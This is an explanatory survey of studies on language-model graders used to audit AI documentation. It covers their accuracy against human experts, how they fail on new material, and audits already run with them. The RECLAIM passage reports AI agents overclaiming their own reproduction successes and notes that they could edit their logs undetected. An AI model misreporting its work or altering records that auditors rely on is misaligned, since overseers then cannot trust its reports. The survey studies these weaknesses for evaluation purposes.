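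After the course ended, the researchers had another model, Claude Fable 5, grade the transcripts. Across 40 exams, only 35% of its grades matched the original grades exactly, but 80% were within one level on the four-level scale. The original grader gave the top grade 20 times, and Claude gave it twice.

Most of the large gap between the two models' grades came from grading the conversation piece by piece. When GPT-5.2 graded the finished transcripts, it also matched the original grades only about a third of the time. The two models matched each other in 65% of cases when both graded whole transcripts.

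The researchers reproduced the fault with a simulated student who knew everything but revealed only one fact per question. Under the rubric, this student should have received the second-highest grade at most. But the hidden grader put terms from the reference answer into its guidance for the interviewer, whose questions then gave away part of the answer. The grader awarded the top grade, two levels higher than a new grade based on the whole transcript. The exam had passed 619 automatic checks before it went live, but these used conversations with 11 other simulated students, none of whom behaved this way.

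Software that splits a long document into sections might cause similar errors. Suppose page 3 of a system card says outside experts tested the model, and page 90 says they tested only an earlier version. A grader that decides whether the criterion is met after reading only page 3 will miss the qualification. To avoid this, the software could collect every relevant passage before asking the grader for a verdict.

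The experiment does not establish which grades were right. The two researchers also graded ten of the transcripts, a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases. The researchers gave the same grade on six, and the two models did on seven. On one transcript the researchers were two levels apart, partly because they had combined the parts of the exam differently. The stated policy was to base the grade on the weakest part, but averaging the parts gave a different grade. Consistently applying one rule halved the disagreement between them.

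### Separating findings from verdicts

Once a grader has judged each part, a program can combine the results, because that takes no further judgement. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose publishing research as structured packages that AI agents can inspect. In their review system, a program first runs mechanical checks, such as whether every claim points to an experiment that exists. A language model then judges whether the experiment supports the claim. A claim that a method improves on earlier work needs a baseline for comparison, and a claim about causes needs an experiment that isolates the cause.

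The model scores six aspects of the package from 1 to 5 and lists each problem with its severity and an exact quotation. The overall grade depends on the average score and on a minimum for each aspect.

A grader can describe a document correctly and still give it the wrong grade. If acceptance requires an average of at least 4 and no score below 3, a document with scores of 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2 fails on both counts, with an average of 3.83. A model that does the arithmetic itself might round the average up to 4 and overlook the minimum. It might also report a critical problem in one area and still score that area 4. These errors can't occur if the model reports only its findings and fixed code applies the penalties, calculates the average and issues the verdict. Xu and colleagues' five yes-or-no questions would suit this arrangement.

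Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, put part of this idea into practice. They gave four AI agents the task of reproducing the main results of 100 machine learning papers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, audited each attempt. It listed any violations by type and severity and proposed a score from 0 to 10. Fixed code then applied these rules:

- A high-severity violation, such as copying a number from the paper, reduces the score to 0.
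- A score of 6 or more falls to 1 if the auditor also reports no evidence that the code ran.
- A final score of 8 or more counts as "reproduced", and 6 or 7 as "partial".

The code makes the verdict follow from the findings, but it can't correct a mistaken finding. One wrong high-severity flag is enough to disqualify a successful attempt. The code also depends on a score that the model assigns. The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions, and 52 of them scored exactly 8. If the auditor had scored each one a point lower, most would have been classed as partial reproductions.

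Clear rules matter as much as code in a grader. The RECLAIM rubric was inconsistent about printed numbers with no record of a run behind them. Some parts gave such a number a score of 0, but another part allowed a 1, so the verdict was "disqualified" or "unverifiable" depending on which part the model applied.

### Tracing claims to the records behind them

Unlike most document graders, the RECLAIM auditor also had the logs, code and output files of each attempt. It was told to treat the agent's final report as unverified claims. It traced each number to the run that produced it and checked whether the agent had used the right data and settings. If the logs did not settle a question, the auditor could write a script to recalculate the result from the saved outputs, but it did not repeat the experiments.

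The agents' own reports would have been a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. The agents claimed success in 128 of the 359 attempts for which they returned a readable self-assessment. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditor found only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, and the auditor found 27.

To test the auditor, three people graded all 396 attempts that had started, without seeing its scores. Measured against their labels, the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts had an F1 of 0.82. If the people also found 73 successes, they and the auditor would have agreed on about 60, and each side would have accepted about 13 that the other rejected. Because successes were rare, a grader that always answered "reproduced" would have had an F1 of only about 0.31.

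Only one person graded each attempt, so the study can't show how often two people would have disagreed or whether the auditor was as reliable as a person. The published figure covers only the "reproduced" verdict, so it does not show whether people agreed with the high-severity flags that disqualified 53 attempts.

An auditor who uses this approach to check a company's claims needs to know that nobody altered the logs or left out runs. Tracing a published figure to a log shows only that the two agree. In Salunkhe and colleagues' setup, the agents could edit the logs of their own attempts, and no check would have detected a change. A company that selects and supplies its own test logs could also alter them or leave some out.

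## Experiments that move a grader to unfamiliar material

An auditor nearly always uses a grader on documents that differ from the ones its developers tested it on. Researchers have given graders new questions, texts by new writers and new kinds of judgement to make. Some graders lost almost no accuracy, while others did no better than guessing.

### Graders trained for one task

Developers can build a grader by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further on thousands of example verdicts. The grader can be small enough to run on an auditor's own computers, so confidential files don't have to go to an outside company. On tests that resemble their training material, fine-tuned graders often match much larger models.

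In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this success extends further. They ran four fine-tuned graders, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM had been trained to compare two chatbot answers, Prometheus to score one answer, and Auto-J to do both.

| Grader | JudgeLM's test (accuracy) | PandaLM's test (accuracy) | Auto-J's test (agreement) | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
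|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own task but did far worse than the others at choosing between two answers. The format was part of the problem. When Prometheus scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose from 25% to 54%, still 30 points below GPT-4. Auto-J, which had learned both tasks, did best of the four outside its own test and beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test.

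Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned general models into classifiers for a single task. To check this, they trained DeBERTa, a small older model that outputs only a label, on the same data as JudgeLM. DeBERTa was right on 81% of JudgeLM's test, compared with 82% for JudgeLM itself, so JudgeLM's ability to write explanations seems to have added little. On Auto-J's test, however, DeBERTa was right on only 32%, compared with 54% for JudgeLM.

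New instructions had little effect on the fine-tuned graders either. Auto-J was right 58% of the time with a prompt about factual errors in answers to questions, compared with 60% with its usual general prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old output format even when the prompt called for an explanation before the verdict. Auto-J could still follow some instructions, though, since a specific prompt raised its accuracy on a safety benchmark from 72% to 87%.

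The most worrying result for an auditor is that the four graders chose correctly only 17% to 47% of the time in pairs where the wrong answer looked better, for instance because it was longer or more fluent. GPT-4 chose correctly 64% to 77% of the time. A grader with this weakness would favour a well-written system card that contains little information.

GPT-4's lead in the table is partly an artefact, because GPT-4 supplied the reference verdicts for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests. All of these models are also obsolete. But newer experiments with fine-tuned graders found losses too, and show more clearly where they come from.

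### New questions and newer answers

Swapping test sets changes the questions, the answers and often the format at once. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, separated the effect of new questions from that of answers by newer models.

The questions were competition-style maths problems and multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, all with known answers, so the right verdict did not depend on opinion. Nine models answered each question 20 times. On the maths problems, four older models got 17% to 26% of their answers right and five mostly newer ones got 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one by the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one.

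Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned three open models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, as judges. Some versions learned from the older models' answers and others from the newer models' answers. Two of the study's measures are:

- **Future-proofing:** for a judge trained on old answers, its accuracy on new answers minus its accuracy on old ones.
- **Refresh advantage:** on new answers, the accuracy of a judge trained on new answers minus that of a judge trained on old ones.

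On the maths problems, future-proofing was negative for every model and training method, so all the judges did worse on newer answers. Refresh advantage was consistently positive. It was largest with direct preference optimisation, which trains on bad example verdicts as well as good ones.

Unfamiliarity explains at least part of the loss in accuracy. If newer answers were simply harder to judge, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes can be more plausible, then judges trained on new answers should also have done worse on them. Those judges were more accurate on new answers than on old ones.

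Performance fell much less when judges trained on new answers graded old ones. These judges did about as well as judges trained on old answers, and sometimes better. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers gave more balanced results than training on either set alone.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of new questions separately. They gave the judges fresh answers to questions from the training set and answers to questions the judges had never seen. Every judge was less accurate on the unseen questions.

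A question in these experiments corresponds roughly to a criterion in an audit, and an answer to a document. An auditor who fine-tunes a grader on 2025 system cards should therefore expect it to do worse on later cards if their style or content changes, and to need more training. If a regulator adds a criterion, the grader may be less accurate on that criterion even when the documents are familiar. The parallel is loose because Singh and colleagues' judges chose between two answers, while an audit grader judges one document by itself.

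### When a different model writes the text

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders that decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. All four were specialised safety judges rather than general models given a prompt. Four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, wrote the replies in response to 100 harmful requests. The researchers obtained these replies in five ways, some of which distorted the style of the text.

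People rated 6,642 replies from 1 to 5, and replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. For the main comparison, the researchers selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of model and method, so that guessing would be right half the time.

Many of the judges' results were close to guessing. One judge's accuracy varied with which model had written the replies. Applying the same criterion to replies to unaltered requests, it was right 45% of the time when Llama 3.1 8B had written them and 58% of the time when a larger Gemma model had.

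The effect of style also depended on the writer. Replies to plain requests were among the hardest to judge when Llama wrote them but considerably easier when the larger Gemma did. An auditor therefore can't measure the effects of a new company and a new format separately and add them to get the combined effect.

Making a judge stricter or more lenient would not have solved the problem. AUROC measures how well a judge separates harmful replies from harmless ones, regardless of where it draws the line, and a score of 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. One judge's AUROC on Llama's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the style, so that judge could barely tell the two groups apart.

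These figures exaggerate how bad the judges are in ordinary use. To save money, the researchers had people label only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. A judge that is right on 99% of 900 plain refusals and 55% of 100 difficult replies would be about 95% accurate overall, but only 55% accurate if tested on the difficult replies alone. The near-chance results are therefore compatible with the high agreement that earlier studies reported, and the gap between them doesn't measure how much new material reduces a judge's accuracy.

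The labels may also have followed a different rule from the judges. The labellers rated whether the model intended to comply, and counted a reply as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge trained to look for dangerous content could disagree with them on such replies without misreading anything. In that case, part of the loss came from a change in what counted as harmful rather than from the text.

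The judge flagged 6,642 replies as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful. One reason may be that some replies came from runs of up to 10,000 attempts, which can turn up even a judge's rare mistakes. In an audit, a company with access to the grader could likewise keep rewriting a paragraph until it passed.

Accuracy also varied with the subject of the request. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%. The researchers picked those requests using the same labels they scored the judges against, so the improvement is probably overstated. An auditor could still use the idea by having people assess the criteria that a grader handles badly.

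### The same models on two exams

A general-purpose model that follows a written prompt has no narrow training task to overfit, so it might lose less accuracy on new material. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested this on two university exams, one in computer vision (570 students, 35 points) and one in machine learning (1,038 students, about 65 points). Two people had independently graded every submission. For each question, the model received the rubric, a reference solution, guidelines and the student's code.

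The table shows the mean absolute error of five commercial models, in points, against the average of the two human grades. The figure in brackets is that error divided by the average gap between those two grades, which was 2.61 points in computer vision and 5.13 in machine learning.

| Model | Computer vision | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 (0.71) | 3.40 (0.66) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 (0.93) | 3.54 (0.69) |
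| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 (1.28) | 7.53 (1.47) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 (1.36) | 4.37 (0.85) |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 (1.80) | 4.30 (0.84) |

As with the experts' median in AIReg-Bench, a value below 1 does not prove that a model grades better than a person. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did well on both exams. The order of the other three models changed completely from one exam to the other.

For the 17 open models in the study, errors on one exam did not predict errors on the other (the rank correlation was −0.07). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the least accurate in computer vision but tied for the most accurate in machine learning. An auditor choosing an open model for one exam would have gained little from knowing which model did best on the other.

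Leniency did not carry over from one exam to the other either. On the submissions set aside for testing, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 19.8 points in computer vision, where people gave 25.3, and 40.5 in machine learning, where people gave 30.9. Adding 5.5 points to every machine learning grade to correct for the harsh grading in computer vision would have increased the overestimate from 9.6 points to 15.1.

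### A prompt that helps on one exam and harms on the other

Habibullah and colleagues also changed the instructions. The standard prompt described the model as a strict but fair teaching assistant. In a harsher version, they told the model to award the minimum defensible score and give no partial credit for code that doesn't run correctly.

In computer vision, the harsher prompt made all 17 open models less accurate. It raised the error of 14 of them to more than three times the gap between the human graders, and three models gave almost every student zero. In machine learning, it made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate.

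The seven had not become better graders. With the standard prompt, 15 of the 17 open models gave too many points on the machine learning exam, and the harsher prompt cancelled some of the excess. The commercial models proved steadier, but GPT-5.4 showed the same kind of reversal with a lenient prompt:

| GPT-5.4's error | Computer vision | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 4.69 | 4.30 |
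| Lenient prompt | 2.69 | 8.30 |

If an auditor adjusts a prompt until the grader's average score matches the experts' on one set of documents, the adjustment may correct for a bias that exists only in that set. It could double the error on the next set, as it nearly did here.

The instructions to withhold credit caused most of the added error, and the harsh tone had little effect. In three models tested more closely, describing the grader as harsh changed the error by less than two points, while adding both instructions raised it to between 20 and 26 points. The rule against partial credit contradicted the rubric, which required it. In two runs checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions that received zero had an explanation listing points the student had earned. An auditor can look for the same fault by comparing each verdict with the grader's explanation.

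### How much training carries over

Habibullah and colleagues also fine-tuned five small open models on the human grades from one exam or both, then tested them on students whose work they had kept out of the training set. The table gives the average error of the five models.

| Training | Computer vision | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| Grades from the other exam | 3.57 | 5.36 |
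| Grades from the same exam | 1.90 | 3.54 |
| Grades from both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |
| *Gap between the two human graders* | *2.83* | *5.19* |

Training on the other exam's grades brought 54% as much improvement as training on the same exam's grades in computer vision, and 59% as much in machine learning. These are averages, and the models varied widely. In machine learning, training on the computer vision exam cut Llama 3.1 8B's error from 12.30 to 5.02, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's fell only from 6.48 to 6.37, and Gemma 4's rose from 4.66 to 4.79.

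These results are much better than those of Huang and colleagues, whose graders failed badly outside their own tests. This is probably because the graders here faced a smaller change. Both exams came from the same university and asked for code, and the models used the same prompts and output format, whereas Huang and colleagues moved graders from comparing two answers to scoring one. Fine-tuning a grader on last year's compliance files may therefore help with this year's if the rubric and layout are similar, but it is less likely to help with a different task.

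Training on both exams was at least as good on average as training on either one, so mixing document types did no harm here. It also left the models almost unaffected by the harsh prompt, which changed their error by at most 0.32 points.

That immunity may also be a drawback, because a fine-tuned grader that ignores a badly chosen instruction may also ignore a necessary one, as Auto-J did when the researchers asked it about factual errors. If a regulator begins to require the outside reviewer's name, the auditor needs a grader whose verdicts change with the prompt. A general-purpose model with a new prompt may be the safer choice until experts have labelled enough documents under the new rule.

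### Judging research proposals

The graders discussed so far judged answers or code, mostly on tasks that had a correct solution. Some audit criteria are more open-ended, such as whether a company's tests address its most important risks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a similarly open-ended question: which of two proposals for AI safety research is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and judged with strong confidence after the discussion.

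This left 92 pairs. To estimate how well a person would do, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. These scores favoured the same proposal as the labels 77% of the time.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The others scored as low as about 41%, all within the range that guessing could produce. If all 19 models had tossed a coin for each pair, the best would have reached 60% about four times in ten. Fable 5 was probably doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as the researchers increased its reasoning effort. When it scored each proposal separately, as an audit grader would, its score rose from 46% to 58%.

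Some of the errors came from applying the wrong standard. People and models received the same scoring guide, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, the models based 42% of their explanations on that question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question, far fewer than guessing would get. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

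An audit grader could make a similar mistake. If a company opens its file by stating what it aims to show, the grader may judge whether the file achieves that aim instead of whether it meets the criterion.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough to work with. People had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 used few words of reasoning and could not search the web. Other evidence on whether more resources would help is mixed:

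- In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), ten models judged 300 papers from six disciplines. Structured tools raised the scores of Fable 5 and three Qwen models from between 20 and 33 to between 47 and 52 on one of the benchmark's two scales, though that still earned only a D. With the same tools, Claude Opus 4.8 reached just 34.5.
- In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents proposed small experiments based on a recent paper and predicted how they would turn out. The agents' own reading and searching did not measurably improve their predictions. The researchers also found no evidence that the experiment an agent ranked first was better than the one it had written first.

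### Whether stronger models grade better

When Sarah Wang reran TASTE in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Guessing on 92 pairs will often give a score a few points below 50%, so a below-chance score doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers the worse proposals. But the rerun provides no evidence that newer models have closed the gap with people.

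GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are apparently the top two models on the general capability index of the research organisation Epoch AI. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the top two, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees on real tasks from its own work. Baig and colleagues had found the same mismatch in August, when Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite leading results on general tests of AI agents.

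Stronger models often grade better. GPT-4 was more reliable than the small fine-tuned judges of its time, and on the exams the best commercial models beat every open model that had no extra training. These tasks had a rubric with a reference solution, or answers that a capable model could check for itself, so a model that could solve the problem had an advantage. Choosing between research proposals depends more on priorities that experts hold but rarely write down, and skill at mathematics or programming may not help a model learn them.

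Getting better at following instructions could even make a model a worse grader, if it leads the model to give more weight to the question than to the scoring guide. TASTE's results fit this explanation, but they don't show whether the bias grows as models improve.

A high general ranking is a good reason for an auditor to include a model in a trial, but neither the ranking nor good results from the model's previous version can replace the trial.

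### From exams and proposals to documentation

None of these graders read a system card or a compliance file. Studies that use medical checklists are closer to that task. The chatbots that Forero and colleagues tested were far too generous on PRISMA and much closer to the experts on PRIOR. Both the checklist and the type of document changed between the two tests, so either could explain the difference.

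A controlled experiment would keep the grader, the prompt, the criterion and the experts the same and change only the documents. For instance, experts could label whether each of 100 system cards and 100 trial reports "states who ran the evaluation". If the grader's specificity were 85% on the cards and 60% on the trial reports, the difference would come from the documents. A second comparison could keep the cards and change only the wording of the criterion.

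Until auditors have such results for their own documents, they have to judge which existing results apply. For a criterion of presence, the easiest kind, the loss may be smaller than on the exams. But an exam grader also has a reference solution, which an audit grader usually lacks. When Habibullah and colleagues removed the reference solution from the prompt, Gemini Flash-Lite went from grading 1.78 points too low to grading 3.30 points too high. An audit has no model answer for what a particular company should have disclosed, so the grader has to rely on the criterion's definition and examples.

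The safety judges' near-chance accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy in audits, because the researchers tested them on difficult replies, many with a distorted style. The 13-point difference between two writers is more relevant, because a similar gap between two companies' documents could skew their ranking.

The TASTE results matter most for criteria that require an overall opinion, such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Experts are likely to disagree on these at first. Even after discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed only 77% of the time, so a grader that matched one expert perfectly could still disagree with another on nearly a quarter of the clearest cases.

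## Audits already run with language-model graders

Researchers have already used language-model graders on AI developers' own documents, often with less checking than in medicine. Before auditing 21,041 trial reports, Srinivasan and colleagues tested their model on 50 articles that other people had labelled, but the cheapest audit of AI documentation had no such test.

### Fifty models for under three dollars

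Mamirov and colleagues' AI Transparency Atlas (December 2025) ranks 50 AI models by how completely their developers document them. For each item in a 100-point rubric, software wrote queries for Perplexity, a web search service, which returned passages from model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models, which saw only these passages, then voted on whether the item was "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".

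No expert judged any of the same items, so the study has no sensitivity, specificity or kappa. Mamirov and colleagues write that they "validated" the software on vision, multimodal, open-source and closed-source systems, but this means only that it ran on all of them, which a program that gave every model the same score could also have done. Outsiders can't recalculate a score because Mamirov and colleagues don't name the three models that vote, give the number of points for "mentioned", or explain what happens when all three votes differ.

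The size of the rubric is unclear. The text refers to 23 subsections, but the table lists 36, and the weights of those 36 add up to 100. The audit produced 1,150 verdicts if the rubric had 23 subsections and 1,800 if it had 36. The figure of 23 may be left over from an earlier draft, but if the software graded only 23 subsections, the table doesn't show the rubric used to produce the scores.

In the Atlas, xAI is among the leaders with about 80%. In the same month, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual ranking by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave xAI 14 out of 100. Both scores could be right under their own rubrics. The Index devotes 34 of its 100 points to data, computing power and other inputs, of which xAI earned at most three, while the Atlas gives 45 points to risks and safety tests. The Index also scored an older model, Grok 3. The 66-point gap therefore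 doesn't show how many mistakes the Atlas's graders made, which only expert verdicts under the Atlas's own rubric could establish.

A check against experts can also be too small to help. Bahiru and Kakadiaris's *Codecard* used GPT-4o to grade the code repositories of 12 AI projects on five criteria, including documentation and testing. Three experts had first scored two of the projects, and GPT-4o's concordance with them was 0.982, where 1 means identical scores. This figure is based on ten numbers, and the researchers used the same two projects to choose GPT-4o over four other models. The choice of model mattered, because the five models' scores for testing in one project ranged from 0 to 1. The paper also reports two different GPT-4o scores, 0.82 and 1.00, for the design of the other project.

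### When a search finds nothing

In the Atlas, "absent" means "No relevant information found". Suppose the developer of Larch-2 publishes the number of test items in an appendix, but the search returns only the executive summary and a blog post. All three models correctly report that the passages contain no number, and Larch-2 loses the points. The votes and the score would be the same if the developer had never published the number.

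Neither a vote nor a more capable grader can correct this error, because the models never receive the number. The error also affects some companies more than others, since it depends on where they publish and how well a search service indexes those pages.

The Atlas's main finding is about missing information. Each item is worth 4 points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of 200 possible points on deception (74%), 124 on hallucinations (62%) and 116 on child safety (58%). Developers may well neglect these subjects, but the figures also count as missing any passage that the search failed to find. Some models may also have lost points on items that hardly apply to them, because the graders had no "not applicable" label.

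An auditor can measure search failures separately, for example by collecting 50 statements known to be in the documents and counting how many the search returns. If it returns 40, a fifth of the disclosures never reach the grader, and its sensitivity can hardly exceed 80%. The auditor should also save the queries and the passages, and report "not found in these documents" instead of "absent".

### An agent that searched while people scored

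*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI agent's searches with people's. Seven of the 13 companies in the Index submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, team members and an agent built on Claude 4 searched for the information separately. The agent could run up to ten searches per indicator (the Index's word for a criterion), only on the company's own sites, and could open PDF files. Annotators from the team then compared the results. The table shows their counts, added up across the six companies.

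| Subject of the indicators | Company-indicator pairs | People found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other inputs | 204 | 17 | 3 |
| The model and its release | 180 | 15 | 23 |
| Use, policies and monitoring | 216 | 16 | 52 |
| All | 600 | 48 | 78 |

The agent alone would have missed information on 8% of the pairs, and the people alone on 13%. The agent did best on facts scattered over many web pages, such as a company's usage policies. It did worst on inputs, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the need to read a few documents in depth. Checking the methods in a long system card also requires reading in depth. The counts leave out anything that both the agent and the people missed.

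The people mostly erred by missing things, but the agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant. Recognizing such material often took deep expertise, so the team reviewed every item the agent found. Wan and colleagues don't report how many items they rejected, which an auditor would need to know to estimate the work involved.

People did all the scoring. Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89.4% of them. The average score at that stage was about 31 out of 100. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, their kappa was about 0.75.

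The agent also scored every indicator 0 or 1, but the team used none of these scores, and the published comparison covers only the searches. Comparing the 600 unused scores with the team's would give a direct estimate of a grader's sensitivity and specificity on real company documents, which most audits lack.

Each company could then respond to its scores, and the responses raised the average by 9.71 points, to 40.69. Companies also published new information, so the increase doesn't measure only the team's mistakes. A company knows where it has disclosed something, so asking it is an easy way to catch failed searches, though not undeserved points.

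### Models that check a related model

Developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they commit to. When a developer revises its framework, it may also publish an account of the changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) used a grader for the harder question of how many of the material changes a reader could identify from that account.

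Claude Fable 5.1 made the first pass. It traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of versions and judged each material change:

- **Announced:** the account tells the reader that this commitment changed and in which direction.
- **Partially announced:** the account names the commitment or its general class, but not the direction or substance of the change.
- **Silent:** the account doesn't identify the change at all.

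Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least once every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The model coded the change as announced. Zhu later changed the coding to partially announced, because a reader can't tell from "adjusting" that the reviews became less frequent.

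Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, including every material change where the model reported low confidence. Zhu then spot-checked 45 of the other 466 rows, changed one, and accepted the rest. One change in 45 suggests an error rate of about 2%, but with so small a sample it could be as high as 12%.

The same model then repeated the whole task three times under a revised codebook. At least one run disagreed with the existing codes on 249 rows. Zhu re-examined those rows and had fresh copies of the model code them blind. This process revised 125 verdicts on whether a change was announced, moving 84 of them from silent to partially announced. The share of material changes counted as silent fell from 53% to 30%.

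The spot check gave little warning of this, and it had passed the Microsoft row. Some of the 125 changes were in rows Zhu had already reviewed individually, and some came from interpretations of the rules that Zhu settled only before the re-examination. Many of Zhu's notes on the first pass begin with "Agree", so Zhu could apparently see the model's verdict, as could the reviewers of the trial audit. A reviewer who sees a reasonable verdict and interprets the rule as the grader does will find slips, but not a flaw in that interpretation.

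The re-examination barely changed some of the findings. A stricter measure, which counts partially announced changes as undisclosed, fell only from 67% to 64%, because most of the recoding was between those two categories. Developers were also still more likely to leave weakened commitments unannounced than strengthened ones (70% against 52%). An auditor can use the same kind of re-examination to find out which conclusions depend on a doubtful boundary between categories.

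Two other Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, each coded a sample of 50 rows as a further check. On the 33 rows where the three-way choice arose, they agreed with the final codes 76% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.6, below the 0.667 minimum Krippendorff set for tentative conclusions. When asked only whether a change was silent, they agreed 94% of the time.

The two models' alpha with each other was 0.79, so they agreed more with each other than with Zhu. The three repeat runs also agreed more with each other, at about 0.86, than with Zhu's codes at the time, at 0.70. As with other panels of graders, this agreement shows that the models apply the codebook consistently, but not that they apply it correctly. Their disagreements were more useful because they showed that the boundary between "announced" and "partially announced" was unclear.

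After the re-examination, the repeat runs' agreement with the codes rose from 0.70 to about 0.85. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhu reopened only the rows where at least one run had differed from the codes, and revising those rows could raise agreement but could hardly lower it. On the other 461 rows, all three runs had matched the existing codes, so any mistake they shared with Zhu is still in the codes.

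The coders are Claude models, made by Anthropic, and 165 of the 392 changes for which a developer's account exists are to Anthropic's own framework. If the models read Anthropic's announcements charitably, agreement among them wouldn't reveal it. They judged that 62% of Anthropic's changes were not fully announced, compared with 66% for the other developers. This shows no obvious sign of bias, but both figures come from the same coders. A model from another company would have been a better check.

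An independent human coder would have been better still, and Zhu calls the lack of one the study's most consequential limitation. Zhu designed the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled every dispute. Zhu has released the 50-row sample so that someone else can code it.

The study's record-keeping is a better example for auditors. Zhu saved every framework with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later edit, and found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Meta, for instance, deleted the words "match or" from a statement of which models its framework covers, so a model that only equals the best existing ones no longer seems to fall under it. An auditor who kept only a link and a version number couldn't tell whether a later verdict differed because of the grader or the document.

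### Expert work that could supply reference labels

People have already labelled a few system cards in enough detail to test a grader. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should report about benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Its criteria cover details such as the number of test items, how testers prompted the model and the scores of human experts. Each criterion has a minimum for partial credit and a longer list of requirements for full credit. One criterion, which the Atlas would fail, is that a report relying on an automatic grader should state how that grader compared with people or other graders.

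In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM by hand to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of them reached verdicts independently, recording the relevant text and a reason for each. All three then met to settle disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment and published the reasons along with the verdicts.

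These labels are better than most material used to test graders because they concern real system cards and include many failures, which an auditor needs to estimate specificity. For any one test, the Gemini report at least partially met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. No report gave an example question or fully described how the testers had elicited the model's abilities.

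The roughly 200 labels would still be a modest test set. They come from only three documents, so they can't show how a grader's accuracy varies between companies. Reed and colleagues don't report how often the analysts agreed before their meetings, and they write that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their assessments. All three analysts helped to write STREAM, so they may have applied intentions that the rubric doesn't state. Because the labels are public, they may be in a newer model's training data.

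The paper gives the criterion on example questions three different numbers, so anyone using its criteria should match them by wording. Some verdicts also depend on outside knowledge. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions with one correct answer each, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's makers recommend a harder format with several correct answers, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A grader given only OpenAI's report couldn't detect that the single-answer format might have hidden an improvement.

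Splitting the judgement into narrow criteria and recording reasons probably makes labels more consistent than general ratings. For *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark of automatically written documentation, two doctoral students rated the quality of 100 model and data cards from 1 to 5. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.44, despite detailed rubrics and practice examples.

### Writing to the rubric

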